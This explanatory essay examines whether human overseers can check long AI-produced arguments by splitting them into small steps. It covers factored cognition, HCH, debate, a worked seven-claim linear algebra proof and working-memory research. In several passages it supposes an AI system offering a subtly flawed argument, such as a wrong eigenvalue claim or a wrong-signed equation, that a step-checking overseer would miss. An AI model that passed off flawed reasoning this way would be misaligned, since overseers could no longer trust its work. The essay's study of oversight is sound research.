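# Can People Check Long Arguments Built from Simple Steps and Unfamiliar Concepts?

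## The problem of checking reasoning that no one can hold in mind

People who train or rely on AI systems need some way to tell good output from bad. An overseer is a person who must judge whether an AI system's answer or reasoning is right. This is easy when the answer can be tested quickly, such as by running a program to see whether it crashes. It is much harder when the answer rests on a long argument in a field the overseer never studied. The overseer then has only the argument to judge by, and it may be more than anyone can keep in mind at once.

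The clearest cases in 2026 came from mathematics. In September OpenAI published a 166-page AI-written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians accept the result but learn little from the paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complains that it does not explain which parts are important and which are routine. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released about 17 million lines of computer code because a printed proof would be far too long for any human to check, he explained in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Someone reading one line a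 second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to read the code. Alpöge says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude's work then went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics.

Computers checked both proofs. Both systems wrote formal versions in the programming language Lean, which has a small core program, called the kernel, that tests whether a chain of logic has gaps. This check settles whether the two theorems are true, but not whether the argument people read is the one the machine checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and finds that the code often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of certain functions than the paper does. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison,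 still thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs. An overseer who reads the paper to learn why the theorem holds may therefore be reading reasoning that no kernel has checked.

Outside mathematics, there is usually no kernel to check the reasoning. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives two examples: designing the best transit system for a city, and deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which can take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. An overseer of such work has to read the prose and rely on their own judgement. Good prose used to be a clue that the reasoning was sound, since weak mathematicians also tended to write badly and stress the wrong things. The mathematician Terence Tao argues in Live Science's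 *Proof by intimidation* that AI has made this clue unreliable.

This problem matters mainly when people must judge work they could not have done themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe in *AI safety via debate* how oversight gets harder by degrees. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block. A person can't demonstrate a backflip in an unfamiliar body, but can watch the robot's attempt and judge whether it worked. Only a player about as strong as AlphaZero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, can tell whether one of its moves is good. An overseer may miss a subtle flaw in an answer and, when a second system points it out, may also be unable to tell whether the criticism is sound.

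### Many small checks in place of one large one

The overseer may be able to check a long argument without ever taking in the whole. A step is one inference in an argument, from stated premises to one conclusion. If the starting premises are true and every step is sound, the final conclusion is true, even if no one has ever held the entire argument in mind. The Lean kernel checks proofs about prime numbers this way, without using any knowledge of what prime numbers are for. The proposal is to test how far one person, or many people, can do the same with arguments that nobody has written in code.

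Factored cognition means splitting a hard thinking task into many small, mostly independent tasks, each with little context. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research non-profit Ought, introduces it with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and may hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also gets 15 minutes by its own clock, but its reply arrives at once. If every copy can use 100 copies of its own, two layers give 10,100 helpers and about 2,500 hours of thought, though no helper thinks for more than 15 minutes. Ought leaves open which tasks would stay out of reach. Its interest is practical. A later Ought tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, contrasts systems in which people supervise each reasoning step with those in which they supervise only the final results.

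HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", takes the thought experiment to its limit. It is an idealised tree of copies of one person, each with limited time, who answer questions by passing subquestions to further copies. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) described a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. A commenter on the post worked out how Hugh might attack a mathematical conjecture. Hugh decides that he could prove it if he had three smaller results, and asks the machine for each. A copy of Hugh breaks the first of these into three smaller results again, and so on until some copy can simply write out a proof. Nobody could build HCH, but Christiano offered it as a precise description of what a person would conclude with unlimited help. Others, including Rafael Harth, who has written at length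 on factored cognition, doubt that even the ideal version would be very capable.

Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge decides who is right. Each system gains only by winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In Go, a judge who cannot assess AlphaZero's move can have a second copy of AlphaZero reply and let the two play to the end, when even a novice can count the score. That game is only one path through a vast tree of possible games, but it is evidence about the whole tree if both players are strong. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as a hypothesis to test. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of debate when both debaters are far more intelligent than the judge.

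### What makes an argument hard to follow

All these schemes cut reasoning into pieces, and whether that helps depends on what made the reasoning hard in the first place.

Cutting an argument into pieces most directly removes the difficulty of having too many steps. The code for the Riemann hypothesis is too long for a human reader, at 17 million lines. More readers or more time would help in principle, and a reader who finishes one piece can forget it and go on to the next.

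A step can be hard to check because it relates too many things at once, even when the checker knows all the concepts. Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, finished a proof around 2019 and was not sure it was right. He told Quanta Magazine (2021) that it had "many moving parts" and that he could not easily tell how far each would move when he shifted one parameter. He knew the concepts, since he had written the proof, but too many quantities depended on one another. Dividing such a proof into smaller steps helps only if someone can find a way to do it so that no step relates more quantities than a person can manage, which is about four in experiments.

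A step can also be hard to check because it mentions unfamiliar concepts. Ought's example of a question that 15 minutes is not enough to answer is what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry breaks spontaneously. The question is short and relates very few things, but a reader who has never met supersymmetry cannot begin to answer it, and shortening it would not help. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* likewise treats lack of domain knowledge and limited cognitive capacity as separate reasons why people give wrong answers. The malpractice case is an example of the first, and games such as chess, which have simple rules but require enormous calculation, are examples of the second.

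People who think about factored cognition disagree most sharply about concepts. Under Christiano's post, a reader asked what HCH could do if each person had one day and ten questions, in a tree ten levels deep. That is about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass one another references to earlier work, but said most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus. They disagree about whether a billion people who each know a little can do the work of one person who has learned the subject.

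### One proof in seven claims

These difficulties appear together in a small example, a textbook exercise in linear algebra. The exercise is to prove that no operator T on R⁷ makes T² + T + I nilpotent. Harth has split the proof into seven claims to show how a judge who knows little mathematics could check part of it.

Readers outside the field won't understand that sentence without definitions of its terms. R⁷ is the set of all lists of seven real numbers, which are called vectors. The zero vector is the list of seven zeros. An operator is a rule that turns each vector into a vector and preserves addition and scaling. For example, doubling a vector before applying the rule gives the same result as doubling it afterwards. T² means applying T twice, and I is the operator that leaves every vector unchanged. Applying T² + T + I to a vector v therefore gives the sum T²v + Tv + v. An operator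 is nilpotent if applying it enough times turns every vector into the zero vector. For example, the rule that sends each pair (x, y) to (y, 0) is nilpotent because applying it twice always gives (0, 0).

The argument relies mostly on one more concept, the eigenvector. Operators usually change a vector's direction as well as its length, but some vectors are only scaled. If Tv = λv for a nonzero vector v and some number λ, then v is an eigenvector of T and λ is its eigenvalue.

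The proof finds one vector that T² + T + I can never turn into zero, however often one applies it.

| Claim | Content | What an overseer needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are a real number λ and a nonzero vector v such that Tv = λv. | A theorem to look up |
| 2 | (T² + T + I)v = (λ² + λ + 1)v. | The meaning of operator, T², I and eigenvector |
| 3 | λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾. | School algebra |
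| 4 | Call this number α. Then α > 0. | School algebra, and the fact that λ is real |
| 5 | From claims 1 to 4: (T² + T + I)v = αv, and αv is nonzero. | Ease with equations |
| 6 | From claims 4 and 5: applying T² + T + I to v a total of k times gives αᵏv, which is nonzero, for every k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. | School algebra, and the fact that operators respect scaling |
| 7 | From claims 1 to 6: T² + T + I is not nilpotent. | The meaning of nilpotent |

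Someone who has never heard of a vector can check Claim 3 with complete confidence, because it requires only school algebra. Multiplying out (λ + ½)² gives λ² + λ + ¼, and adding ¾ gives the left-hand side.

Claims 4 and 6 are nearly as easy. In claim 4, α is at least ¾ because the square of a real number is never negative. In claim 6, each application of the operator multiplies the vector by α again, and powers of a positive number are positive. Both claims depend on a fact from elsewhere. Claim 4 follows only because λ is real, which the line itself doesn't guarantee. To check claim 5, the overseer only has to substitute one expression for another and recall from claim 1 that v is nonzero.

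To check claim 1, the overseer has to find the theorem that every operator on a real space of odd dimension has an eigenvalue. The overseer then has to recognize that it applies because seven is odd, but doesn't have to work through its proof.

Claims 2 and 7 can't be checked without the field's own concepts. Claim 2 holds because T²v = T(Tv) = T(λv) = λTv = λ²v, and adding Tv = λv and Iv = v gives the result. Each step applies a definition. Checking claim 7 requires knowing what "nilpotent" means. For a reader who does, it is the shortest inference of all, because v never becomes zero however many times T is applied.

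A small change to the exercise shows why it matters which claim an overseer checks. Replace R⁷ by R², the flat plane, and let T turn every vector by 120 degrees. A vector, the same vector turned by 120 degrees and the same vector turned by 240 degrees always add up to zero, so T² + T + I is the zero operator, which is nilpotent, and the statement is false in the plane. An AI system could still offer the same seven claims for it with the 7 changed to a 2, and claim 3 would still be true. The error would be in claim 1, because a rotation by 120 degrees has no real eigenvalue. An overseer who checked only the claims that need no more than school algebra would miss it.

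The half-dozen terms in this example can be defined in two paragraphs, because each depends on one or two others and the lowest layer consists of lists of numbers. In most of current mathematics, and in a good deal of law or medicine, a definition depends on terms that have definitions of their own, many layers deep. Can a correct argument always be rewritten so that a person who can handle plain logic and school algebra, but lacks the concepts of the field, can check every step using only the premises and definitions that come with it? If so, how much longer does the argument become?

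## How many things a person can relate in one step

A step is small enough to check only if one person can consider all of it at once. Psychologists have tried to measure this limit since the 1950s. Their best-known figures, seven and four items, come from memory tests. An overseer reading an argument on a page faces a somewhat different limit, which is how many things a person can relate to one another in a single decision.

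### From seven items to four chunks

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, compared two kinds of experiment. In one, people heard a single tone and placed it on a scale of loudness or pitch. They could tell about seven categories apart. In the other, people heard a list and could repeat about seven items. Miller called it "a fundamental mistake" to treat these two limits as the same.

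His argument depends on how much information each item carries, which he measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so a person who recalls seven digits has kept about 23 bits. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits. People recall about five such words, though a fixed limit of 23 bits would allow only two or three. They recall only about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each. Memory is therefore limited by the number of items, and that limit depends little on how much information each item carries.

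Miller called these items chunks. A chunk is a group of things that a person remembers as one unit because they have learned it as one. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, gives the example of the letters "fbicbsibmirs". Someone who spots the American acronyms FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has four chunks to remember instead of twelve letters.

Miller suspected that the appearance of the number seven in so many places was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Cowan reviewed several more decades of experiments and put the limit at three to five chunks, with an average of about four.

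Cowan's figure is lower because he relied on stricter tests. People with enough time repeat a list under their breath or group its items, and then no one can tell how many chunks they are keeping. Cowan used experiments that prevent this. In some, people say one word over and over while the items appear. In others, more items flash up than anyone can rehearse. He left out tests in which the display stays in view during recall, because a person could report a few items, look again and report a few more.

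Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, describe one of the tests behind the figure of four. A person briefly sees some coloured squares, then a blank screen, then the squares again with one of them marked. The person has to say whether that square has changed colour. Suppose there are N squares and the person has kept k of them in mind. The marked square is one of those k with probability k/N, and then the answer is correct. Otherwise the person guesses, and is right half the time. The chance of a correct answer is therefore k/N + ½(1 − k/N), whether or not the colour has changed. Adding the chances for the two cases and subtracting 1 leaves k/N, which gives a formula for k:

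k = N × (share of changes noticed + share of non-changes recognised − 1)

For example, someone who sees eight squares and is right 75% of the time in both cases has kept 8 × (0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 4 of them in memory. Young adults often score between 3 and 4.

An overseer with a written argument is in the situation that Cowan excluded, because the premises stay in view and the overseer can reread any they forget.

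### Storing and relating

Written arguments can still be hard to follow. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, explain this by distinguishing the information a person stores for later from the information a person is using to decide something now. To add 79 and 86, a person first adds 9 and 6 to get 15, then keeps the 5 and carries the 1. The person next adds 7, 8 and 1, which are all in use because the result depends on them together. The 5 is stored during this step because it doesn't affect the result of 7 + 8 + 1.

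Halford and colleagues propose that thinking is limited by how many variables a person can relate to one another at the same time. They call the number that a single decision requires its relational complexity.

A unary relation has one variable and assigns a property to one thing, as in "the dog is big". A binary relation has two variables. In one example, the variables are money and restaurant, because the amount of money people have determines which restaurant they choose. The relation becomes ternary if the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more to people with plenty of money than to people with little. It becomes quaternary if hunger matters too, and makes people extravagant unless they are really poor. The effect of hunger on the choice then depends on both the money and the occasion.

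Four variables in one relation are harder to handle than four variables in two separate relations. Two binary relations link only two pairs of variables, while a quaternary relation links all six possible pairs. If each variable can take ten values, the two binary relations have 10² = 100 combinations each, or 200 in total, while the quaternary relation has 10⁴ = 10,000.

A task can be very long without being hard in this sense. Halford and colleagues rate a task by its most complex step, assuming that people use the easiest method available to them. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but at each step the person needs only the total so far and the next pea. On this account, every line of a 17-million-line proof could be simple enough for its reader to follow.

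A short text can be much harder to understand, as in their example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." It means the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. Readers have to match three verbs with three subjects and two objects, and cannot be sure of any match until they understand the whole sentence.

They estimate that adults can handle about one quaternary relation at a time. They call this a soft limit, since most studies find a range of values. Their evidence in 1998 was indirect. They cited memory studies suggesting a limit of about four chunks, and argued that a variable resembles a chunk because each is a separate unit that can hold any amount of information. They also surveyed 30 academics and graduate students who were used to reading statistical interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Asked for the most complex interaction they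 could read with confidence, ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. The respondents judged their own ability and were not tested.

### An experiment with graphs

Graeme Halford and three colleagues ran the test in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They needed a task that people could not break into easier parts. People break tasks up so readily that an experimenter may measure only the parts. A baker, for example, thinks of creaming butter, sugar and egg as one step.

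Statistical interactions are hard to break into smaller parts. In *What experiments would demonstrate "upper limits of augmented working memory?"*, Raemon (2019) quotes an example from Wikipedia in which French cakes have more sugar if they contain chocolate than if they contain cream, and the reverse is true of Italian cakes. Suppose the French cakes have 30 grams with chocolate and 20 with cream, and the Italian cakes have 20 with chocolate and 30 with cream. The average is then 25 grams for both ingredients and for both countries, so someone who looks only at the ingredient, or only at the country, finds no effect.

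The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with this kind of data. They saw bar graphs of invented data on everyday topics, each with an incomplete description, and chose the wording that matched the graph. A description might begin with a preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones, then add how much stronger that preference is for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. Each further variable modified the relation described so far.

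The researchers kept everything else as equal as possible, so any extra difficulty should come from having to relate more variables at once. Every variable had two values, so a three-way interaction needed 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 bars. They compared it with a pair of two-way interactions, which also needed 8 bars and a similar amount of text. They compared a four-way interaction with a pair of three-way interactions in the same way.

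People were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Their confidence fell as well. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) reports that after the harder problems they made remarks such as "I kept losing information". The researchers concluded that four variables are about the most a person can process.

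The 1998 and 2005 papers count variables differently. The 1998 paper includes the outcome, so a three-way interaction has four variables, three factors plus the outcome. The 2005 paper equates four variables with a four-way interaction, which leaves the outcome out. By the 1998 count, people began to struggle at five variables and were guessing at six. The papers agree better on the graphs, since three-way interactions were the most common limit in the survey and the last level before performance dropped in the experiment. The participants had training in reading such graphs, so the result doesn't show how a newcomer would do.

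The graph and the text stayed in view throughout, so participants could look up any number they had forgotten. The passage Raemon quotes concludes that memory cannot be the limit. Readers don't have to remember variables that are written down, but they still have to relate them. Raemon gives the example of a colleague's diagram of what makes a team productive. He could make sense of any part of it but could not explain the whole, even with the diagram in front of him. He thought that diagrams help people follow more interacting parts, but did not know how many more.

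Halford and colleagues expect some people who meet a relation too complex for them to carry on with a simpler version of the problem, as if they had analysed a three-way experiment two factors at a time. Most of their conclusions will be right, but they will miss whatever depends on all three factors. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warns that workers in high-stress jobs may do this and make the wrong decision, especially under time pressure.

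An overseer could likewise approve a step after checking every pair of conditions in it, and miss an error that appears only when all the conditions hold together. The fall in confidence is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people notice when a problem is too complex for them. But these participants had to complete the descriptions themselves. An overseer usually only has to agree with a finished sentence, and may be less likely to notice that it is too complex to check.

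### Splitting a task, and finding the split

The usual remedy is segmentation, or splitting a task into parts that a person handles one after another. Halford and colleagues describe an experiment in which young children learned, for example, that a red block goes above a green one and the green one above a blue one. Building the tower was easier than saying beforehand whether red or blue would be higher. Children can build it using one relation at a time, placing green on blue and then red on green, but to predict the order they have to combine both relations mentally.

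Some relations lose information when they are split, and Halford and colleagues give a test for this. Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. One list can record who played which game, and another where people played each game. Joining the two lists gives back exactly the original three facts, so a reader could safely take the lists one at a time.

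Now suppose that Mark also played soccer at the school. The second list then has to show soccer at both places. Both lists are accurate, but neither connects people with places, so joining them produces the false statement that John played soccer at the school. Splitting the facts in either of the other two possible ways also creates false statements, so a reader has to consider person, game and place together.

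The same is true of a very simple logical step. If Tom is smarter than John, and John is smarter than Stan, then Tom is smarter than Stan. The first premise means John is second or third, and the second means he is first or second, so a reader needs both to place him second. Even this inference relates three things, which is close to the limit for a reader who can manage about four.

Sometimes a task can be split into easy parts, but those parts are hard to find. A puzzle from John Sweller, an educational psychologist, shows this: If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? People find it surprisingly difficult, even though it fits on one line and requires only knowing the days of the week.

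Arithmetic makes it easy to work out what day tomorrow is if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday. If we number the days from Sunday as 1, Friday is 6. If tomorrow is x, today is x − 1 and the day before yesterday is x − 1 − 2. Five days after that is Friday, so x − 1 − 2 + 5 = 6, or x + 2 = 6. So x = 4, and tomorrow is Wednesday. Each operation relates only three numbers, two inputs and one output.

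The hard part is the planning, which comes before the arithmetic. A reader who starts with "five days after" has no known day to count from. The only known day is Friday, at the end, and to use it the reader has to work out how it relates to the day before yesterday, today and tomorrow. Halford and colleagues attribute the load to this planning in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, their reply to commentators on the 1998 paper. To plan how to split a task, a person usually first has to represent the structure of the whole task, which may already be too much.

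Someone else, such as a teacher or an AI system, can do the planning, but the overseer then has to know whether the plan fits the problem. Suppose an AI system offers the equation x + 1 − 2 + 5 = 6, with one sign wrong. Every later line can be correct, and the answer, Monday, will still be wrong.

In this puzzle the overseer can test the answer without judging the equation. If tomorrow is Monday, then today is Sunday, the day before yesterday was Friday, and five days after that is Wednesday. The puzzle requires Friday, so Monday is wrong. The answer Wednesday passes the same test. Checking is easier than solving here because the overseer starts from the proposed answer and works out each day from a known one, with no need to plan. An overseer who has to judge a transit plan or a malpractice claim rarely has a test like this.

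A person can check every part of an argument and still not know whether the parts add up to the original claim. Halford and colleagues make a related point about proportions. A person can check that 4/8 = 12/24 by working out that each side equals 0.5, without considering all four numbers at once. But to understand why this procedure is valid, they have to understand how all four numbers are related.

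### Disputes about the limit

One of the commentators, the psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone, objected that the theory is too easy to protect from contrary evidence. If someone copes with more variables than it allows, its defenders can say that the person must have grouped some of them (chunking) or taken them in turn (segmentation). He called these "theoretical loopholes". Halford and colleagues reply that such explanations are limited by a rule that people cannot take pieces of information in turn if the meaning of each depends on the others. With a well-tested account of how people do a task, researchers can use this rule to work out how many variables each decision involves. Halford and colleagues add that they had used it to predict effects of complexity in several tasks before anyone observed those effects.

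This is a fair answer for laboratory tasks that psychologists have studied for decades. It helps less with a paragraph of legal argument, because no one has a tested account of how readers work through one. Even for the proportion a/b = c/d, Pascual-Leone counted six variables, because he included the two ratios, while Halford and colleagues counted four.

Two other commentators, Chalmers and McGonigle, doubted that people need to combine relations at all. Animals, even pigeons, that are trained to pick A over B, B over C and so on will later pick B over D without training on that pair. Halford and colleagues reply that a learned preference for some items over others is enough to explain such choices, but that this method works for only a narrow range of tasks. An overseer has to know whether a conclusion follows, and a preference for one answer would not show that.

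Psychologists also disagree about the structure of working memory, the small store of information a person can keep active and use at one moment. Cowan's figure suggests a few slots that each hold one chunk. On a rival view, attention is a resource that people spread over everything they are trying to remember, so each added item makes their memory of the others less precise. Researchers who count items also disagree about the number, and one comparison of mathematical models found the best fit at 6.4 items.

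Morra and colleagues tried to settle whether the number is four or seven, using the coloured squares and another test that usually gives higher scores. In the other test, people learn a key to press for each of nine visual features, then see figures that combine several features and press all the keys that apply. When the squares appeared for only 120 milliseconds, the key-pressing test still gave an estimate about one unit higher. The researchers suggest that people use one unit in the squares test to keep the procedure active. If so, part of the gap between four and seven depends on what researchers count, and an overseer applying an unfamiliar rule can hold fewer of the things the rule relates.

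It is also unclear how separate storing and relating are. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, propose that memory and reasoning have related limits, with memory's counted in items and reasoning's in relationships between items. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people lists of words and then asked for one at random. They made more mistakes on longer lists, mostly by giving another word from the same list. They still knew the words but had lost track of which belonged where. This suggests that the limit on memory is largely a limit on keeping things in relation. *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* accepts that relations are perhaps the most important source of difficulty, but argues that keeping facts in mind for later also takes effort, even if they are unrelated.

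These questions were still unsettled in 2026. Morey, AuBuchon and Elliott (2024), in *The value of a simple theory of working memory*, still defend a limit of three to five things at a time, whatever the material. *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* (September 2026) discusses people who work out an answer in their heads when solving reasoning problems. People with more working memory tend to do this more, and early studies found that people do it less as problems get harder. The evidence is mixed on whether such strategies help explain why people with more working memory also reason better.

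People also differ in how much they can relate. Most two-year-olds can relate two things in one decision, most five-year-olds can relate three, and young adults can relate four, according to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*. Among adults, prior knowledge makes a large difference. Sweller agreed in his commentary that the number of interacting variables is a good measure of difficulty, but he had found that this number depends on expertise, because an expert can treat several things as one when a beginner has to treat them separately. Halford and colleagues accept this. Judging how complex a step is therefore requires knowing who will check it.

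## How a familiar concept saves room, and what it hides

Halford and colleagues call it conceptual chunking when experts treat several related variables as a single concept. This saves room but hides the relations between the variables.

### Velocity as one quantity

Their example is velocity, which is distance divided by time, or V = s/t. Someone who thinks about all three quantities together can work out that doubling the distance and halving the time makes the velocity four times as large. A driver who glances at the speedometer deals with only one variable, the position of a pointer on a dial. A reading of 60 km/h isn't tied to any particular distance or time. To work out how velocity depends on distance and time, the driver has to go back to all three variables.

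While people treat a concept as one unit, they can relate it to other things but can't relate its parts to one another. Treating concepts as units lets people build new concepts from them. For example, acceleration is the change in velocity divided by the time the change takes, or A = (V₂ − V₁)/t. This formula relates four variables, about as many as an adult can manage at once. If each velocity were written as a distance over a time, the formula would relate six. Once acceleration is familiar too, a student can learn that force is mass times acceleration, or F = MA, which relates only three. Halford and colleagues argue that people can keep building more complex concepts this way without ever relating more than four variables at once.

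Some chunks lose no information. If Jenny is the only mother in a problem, "Jenny's child" is as informative as a list that pairs her with each of her children. Velocity loses information, because many different pairs of distance and time give the same velocity.

A familiar concept can hide details that a step depends on. Suppose a driver travels 60 km to a town at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h, and a step in an argument gives the average speed as 45 km/h. A checker who thinks of speed as a single number will see a correct average of 30 and 60. To find the mistake, the checker has to remember that speed is distance divided by time. The outward trip took two hours and the return took one, so the driver covered 120 km in three hours, at an average of 40 km/h. The faulty step contains only three numbers, but checking it requires the distances and times of both trips. A step can therefore look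 simpler than it is, and the checker may not be able to tell from its wording when to go back to a term's definition.

A writer can't remove all of an argument's complexity by inventing more names. Halford and colleagues consider facts such as "John played tennis at the school". If each fact had its own name, such as JTS, a reader could learn everything as pairs: JTS goes with John, JTS goes with tennis, and so on. But whoever assigns the names first has to consider the person, the game and the place together. An AI system could likewise coin a term for a complicated condition and keep every later line short, but the overseer would still have to consider the whole condition at least once, when the argument claims that it holds.

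### What experts remember

The best-known evidence for chunks in expert thinking comes from chess. Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but can rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated his memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. In positions of about 25 pieces from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

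The researchers then put the pieces on random squares. All three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master did no better than the others. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, a later analysis of many such experiments found a small but reliable advantage for experts even on random boards. Experts seem to recognise the few small patterns that appear by chance.

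Chase and Simon used the players' pauses to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Pieces that a player put down less than two seconds apart often defended each other, stood on neighbouring squares or had the same colour. Pieces on either side of a longer pause had little more in common than chance would produce. Over three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three very common types, such as a chain of pawns. The researchers suggested that a player keeps only a label for each pattern in short-term memory and uses it to find the pieces in long-term memory. They expected the master to recall larger chunks than the beginner, but not more of them, yet the master recalled an average of 7.7 chunks and the beginner 5.3.

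*Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) offers an explanation from a different task. A student known as SF listened to random digits, one per second, and repeated them in order. He managed seven at first and 82 after 264 sessions over two years. SF was a competitive runner and learned to hear the digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he turned digits that could not be times into ages or years. When the experimenters chose digits that he could not yet turn into something familiar, his score fell by about 20%. When every group could be a running time, it rose by over 25%.

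His short-term memory had not grown. He almost always used groups of three or four digits, and he got no better at remembering letters. When he recited the alphabet for 20 seconds before recalling a list, he forgot only the last few digits, so the rest must already have been in long-term memory. Before each list, he planned how to arrange the groups into larger groups, and those into still larger ones, so that he could find the digits again. Another participant coded digits as dates and times but had no such plan, and tried to keep all her codes in short-term memory. She got stuck at about 18 digits, or four groups, and quit after about 100 hours.

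SF's system made some connections harder to recall. The experimenters read him one group from the list and asked for the group just before or after it. He took 4.4 seconds on average if both belonged to the same larger group, and 10.1 seconds if they didn't.

In 1995 Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch extended these ideas into a theory of long-term working memory. They proposed that experts learn to put the information they will need into long-term memory very quickly, and keep only the cues for finding it in short-term memory. *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory* (Delaney, 2018) compares this with a rival account, in which chess experts know large patterns of perhaps 12 pieces with open slots for the details that vary. Delaney thinks psychologists may need both. On either account, experts remember more because of what they know about their own field, so an overseer's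 expertise in one subject would help little with an argument in another.

The theory also covers ordinary reading, which is closer to what an overseer does. Ericsson and Kintsch held that a skilled reader can stop for more than 30 seconds without loss of understanding, because the text is already in long-term memory. Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2015), in *Interruptions Disrupt Reading Comprehension*, object that the experiments behind this claim tested only facts that readers could find in a single line. They gave 24 students passages from the SAT, an American college admissions test, with questions that required connecting ideas across a passage. With 15 seconds of arithmetic between paragraphs, the students answered an average of 9.04 of 16 questions correctly, compared with 10.8 without interruptions. In a second experiment, interruptions again lowered scores on these questions, but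 made no difference when students only had to recognise what the text had claimed. Showing a blank screen for 15 seconds before each interruption removed the harm.

Delaney and Ericsson (2016) replied that the text is still in long-term memory after an interruption, but that the reader has to restore access to it. Either way, an overseer who returns to an argument after an interruption may recognise every claim and still have lost some of the connections between them.

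Unfamiliar subjects seem to make this worse. *Working Memory in Text Comprehension* reports that interruptions added about 0.4 seconds per sentence to the reading time of a familiar text, and 1.3 to 1.8 seconds to that of a difficult, unfamiliar one. The comparison is imperfect because the longer delays came from interruptions mid-sentence and the shorter ones from interruptions between sentences.

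Expert memory is also selective. In *Visual Working Memory of Chinese Characters and Expertise*, people who could read Chinese kept an average of 2.4 characters in mind, compared with one for people who could not. But the Chinese readers were no better at noticing that a character had changed font, or at remembering invented characters. Similarly, when a computer model in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* merges two shades of green into one unit, it has room for another colour but recalls each green less exactly.

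Familiar patterns can mislead even experts. Delaney cites an experiment in which the first pattern chess masters recognised in a position constrained their later thinking. Experts checking an argument may face the same danger when a faulty step closely resembles one they have approved many times.

### How a definition becomes a chunk

Cognitive load theory, which studies how the limits of working memory affect learning, uses element interactivity to measure the gap between experts and beginners. Element interactivity is the number of things a person has to consider together to understand something. A list of chemical symbols has low element interactivity however long it is, because a student can learn that Na means sodium without thinking about chlorine.

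Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, work through solving a/b = c for a. Multiplying both sides by b gives ab/b = cb, and canceling b on the left leaves a = cb. They count 28 interacting elements for a beginner and one for someone who knows the method. The 28 include the symbols, the goal, the decision to remove b and the need to treat both sides alike.

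Chen and colleagues call such counts estimates because they depend on a judgement about what the learner already knows. The count of 28 also can't be compared with a limit of four variables, because it includes every symbol and operation. But the example shows how much the count can differ between two readers of the same line.

Someone who has just read a definition is still close to the beginner's position. A writer in the forum discussion *Draft/WIP* suggests that a new concept with five parts takes up five places in working memory until the learner comes to think of it as one thing. Andy Matuschak, who studies tools for learning, similarly argues in *Complex ideas may be hard to learn* that readers get little from a sentence that uses many terms they have just met. They can't hold all the terms in mind, and they haven't had time to store any of them more durably. An overseer who has just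 looked up "nilpotent" has to keep the definition in mind while following the step.

Even well-practised symbols can take effort to use. The Psychonomic Society's *When working memory works with ⺙x* describes an experiment with Chinese characters that were new to the participants. Over several weeks they did more than 6,000 trials, searching for a given character among similar ones. Some characters appeared 20 times as often as others. By the end the participants were right about 95% of the time.

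Participants then learned a digit for each of two characters and immediately solved an equation that used the characters in place of the digits. On two-step equations, they performed over 10% worse with the rarer characters than with the common ones, even though the substitution was trivial and they had practised all the characters for weeks. An overseer who meets a technical term for the second or third time has had far less practice.

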